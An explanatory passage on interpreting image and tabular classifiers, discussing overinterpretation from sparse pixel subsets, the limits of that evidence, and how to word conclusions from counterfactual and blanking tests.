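A sufficient subset of pixels can look nothing like the object the classifier is supposed to recognize. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. For images that the networks classified with at least 99 percent confidence, an average of 2.2 to 2.5 percent of the pixels was enough to maintain that confidence.

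The researchers then kept the top 5 percent of pixels in every picture and blanked the rest. The first three columns of numbers give the accuracy of ordinary networks, and the last gives the accuracy of new networks trained and tested only on the selected pixels.

| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Trained on selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
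| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

Four people classified 100 of these sparse pictures with an average accuracy of 19.2 percent, where guessing would give 10 percent. Their accuracy was 68.2 percent when half of the pixels were visible.

Results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1 percent of a picture to remain at least 90 percent confident. For a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter, Jain and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

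#### Whether the pixels contain a real pattern

Carter, Jain and colleagues argue that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns in the benchmark, because new networks trained on them could classify new pictures. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a trained network also selected the pixels in the test pictures, based on how they affected its confidence in its own prediction. The selection can therefore carry information about that prediction, much as the shape of a removed region can reveal the class.

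New ResNet20 networks reached 94.9 percent accuracy on pixels selected by a ResNet18, but only 92.5 percent when trained and tested on full pictures. The full pictures contained every pixel in the sparse ones, so the advantage probably came from ResNet18's selection.

The patterns also transferred poorly between ordinary networks. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, reached only 25.8 percent on the same pixels. If the pixels contained patterns that all networks learn from CIFAR-10, the second network's accuracy should have been much higher.

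#### Whether the network relies on the pixels

The ordinary networks had not trained on pictures that were 95 percent blank, so unfamiliarity may explain some of their confidence. Even if they had, these experiments would show only that the selected pixels were enough to produce the label when everything else was blank. The full picture may contain many other sets of pixels that are also enough, including one that covers the animal's head. Removing the selected pixels would then leave the label unchanged, just as removing one step does in the either-step model.

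There is evidence that the subsets were not unique. A faster, gradient-based search selected pixels near the edges of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the original search gave a different pattern. For ResNet20, the original search favored the bottom border, but this depended on how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. Breaking ties at random concentrated the selected pixels more in the center.

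The results show that a confident prediction is poor evidence that a network has recognized the object, but they don't show that the network classified the full pizza picture *because of* the plate. Blanking the selected pixels in the full picture would test whether the prediction depends on them, and repeating the search on the remaining pixels would show which others are enough to produce the same label.

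### Wording that matches the test

A statement about a flip should include what stayed the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes explanations that specify both what to change and what to hold fixed. In its example, a classifier returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, so the input (1, 0, 0) gets 0. Changing x₂ to 1 flips the label as long as x₁ stays at 1, regardless of x₃, while changing x₃ to 1 flips it regardless of the other two.

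They computed such explanations for 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. For small neural networks, the median explanation changed one feature but required 17 others to stay fixed to guarantee the new label. For tree-based models, it changed one and required seven to stay fixed. Saying only that changing a feature flips the label would therefore usually leave out most of the conditions that guarantee the flip.

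For a blanking test, the supported statements are as follows.

| Result | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| Removing A flips the label | Given everything else in this input, removing A in this way changes the label. |
| Removing A leaves the label unchanged | Given everything else in this input, the label does not need A under this kind of removal. |
| Removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both flips the label | The label needs at least one of A and B, given everything else in this input. |
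| Keeping only A preserves the label | A is enough when everything else is removed in this way. |
| The label stays the same for every combination of other removals while A is kept | A is sufficient for this label under this kind of removal. |
| Removing A never changes the label, whatever else is removed | A is irrelevant to the label for this input under this kind of removal. |

The dashed segments in Huang and colleagues' figure are the ones the model supposedly did not need. If the test blanked one segment at a time, the model can do without any one dashed segment while all the other segments are present. To conclude that it could do without all the dashed segments, someone would have to blank them all at once.
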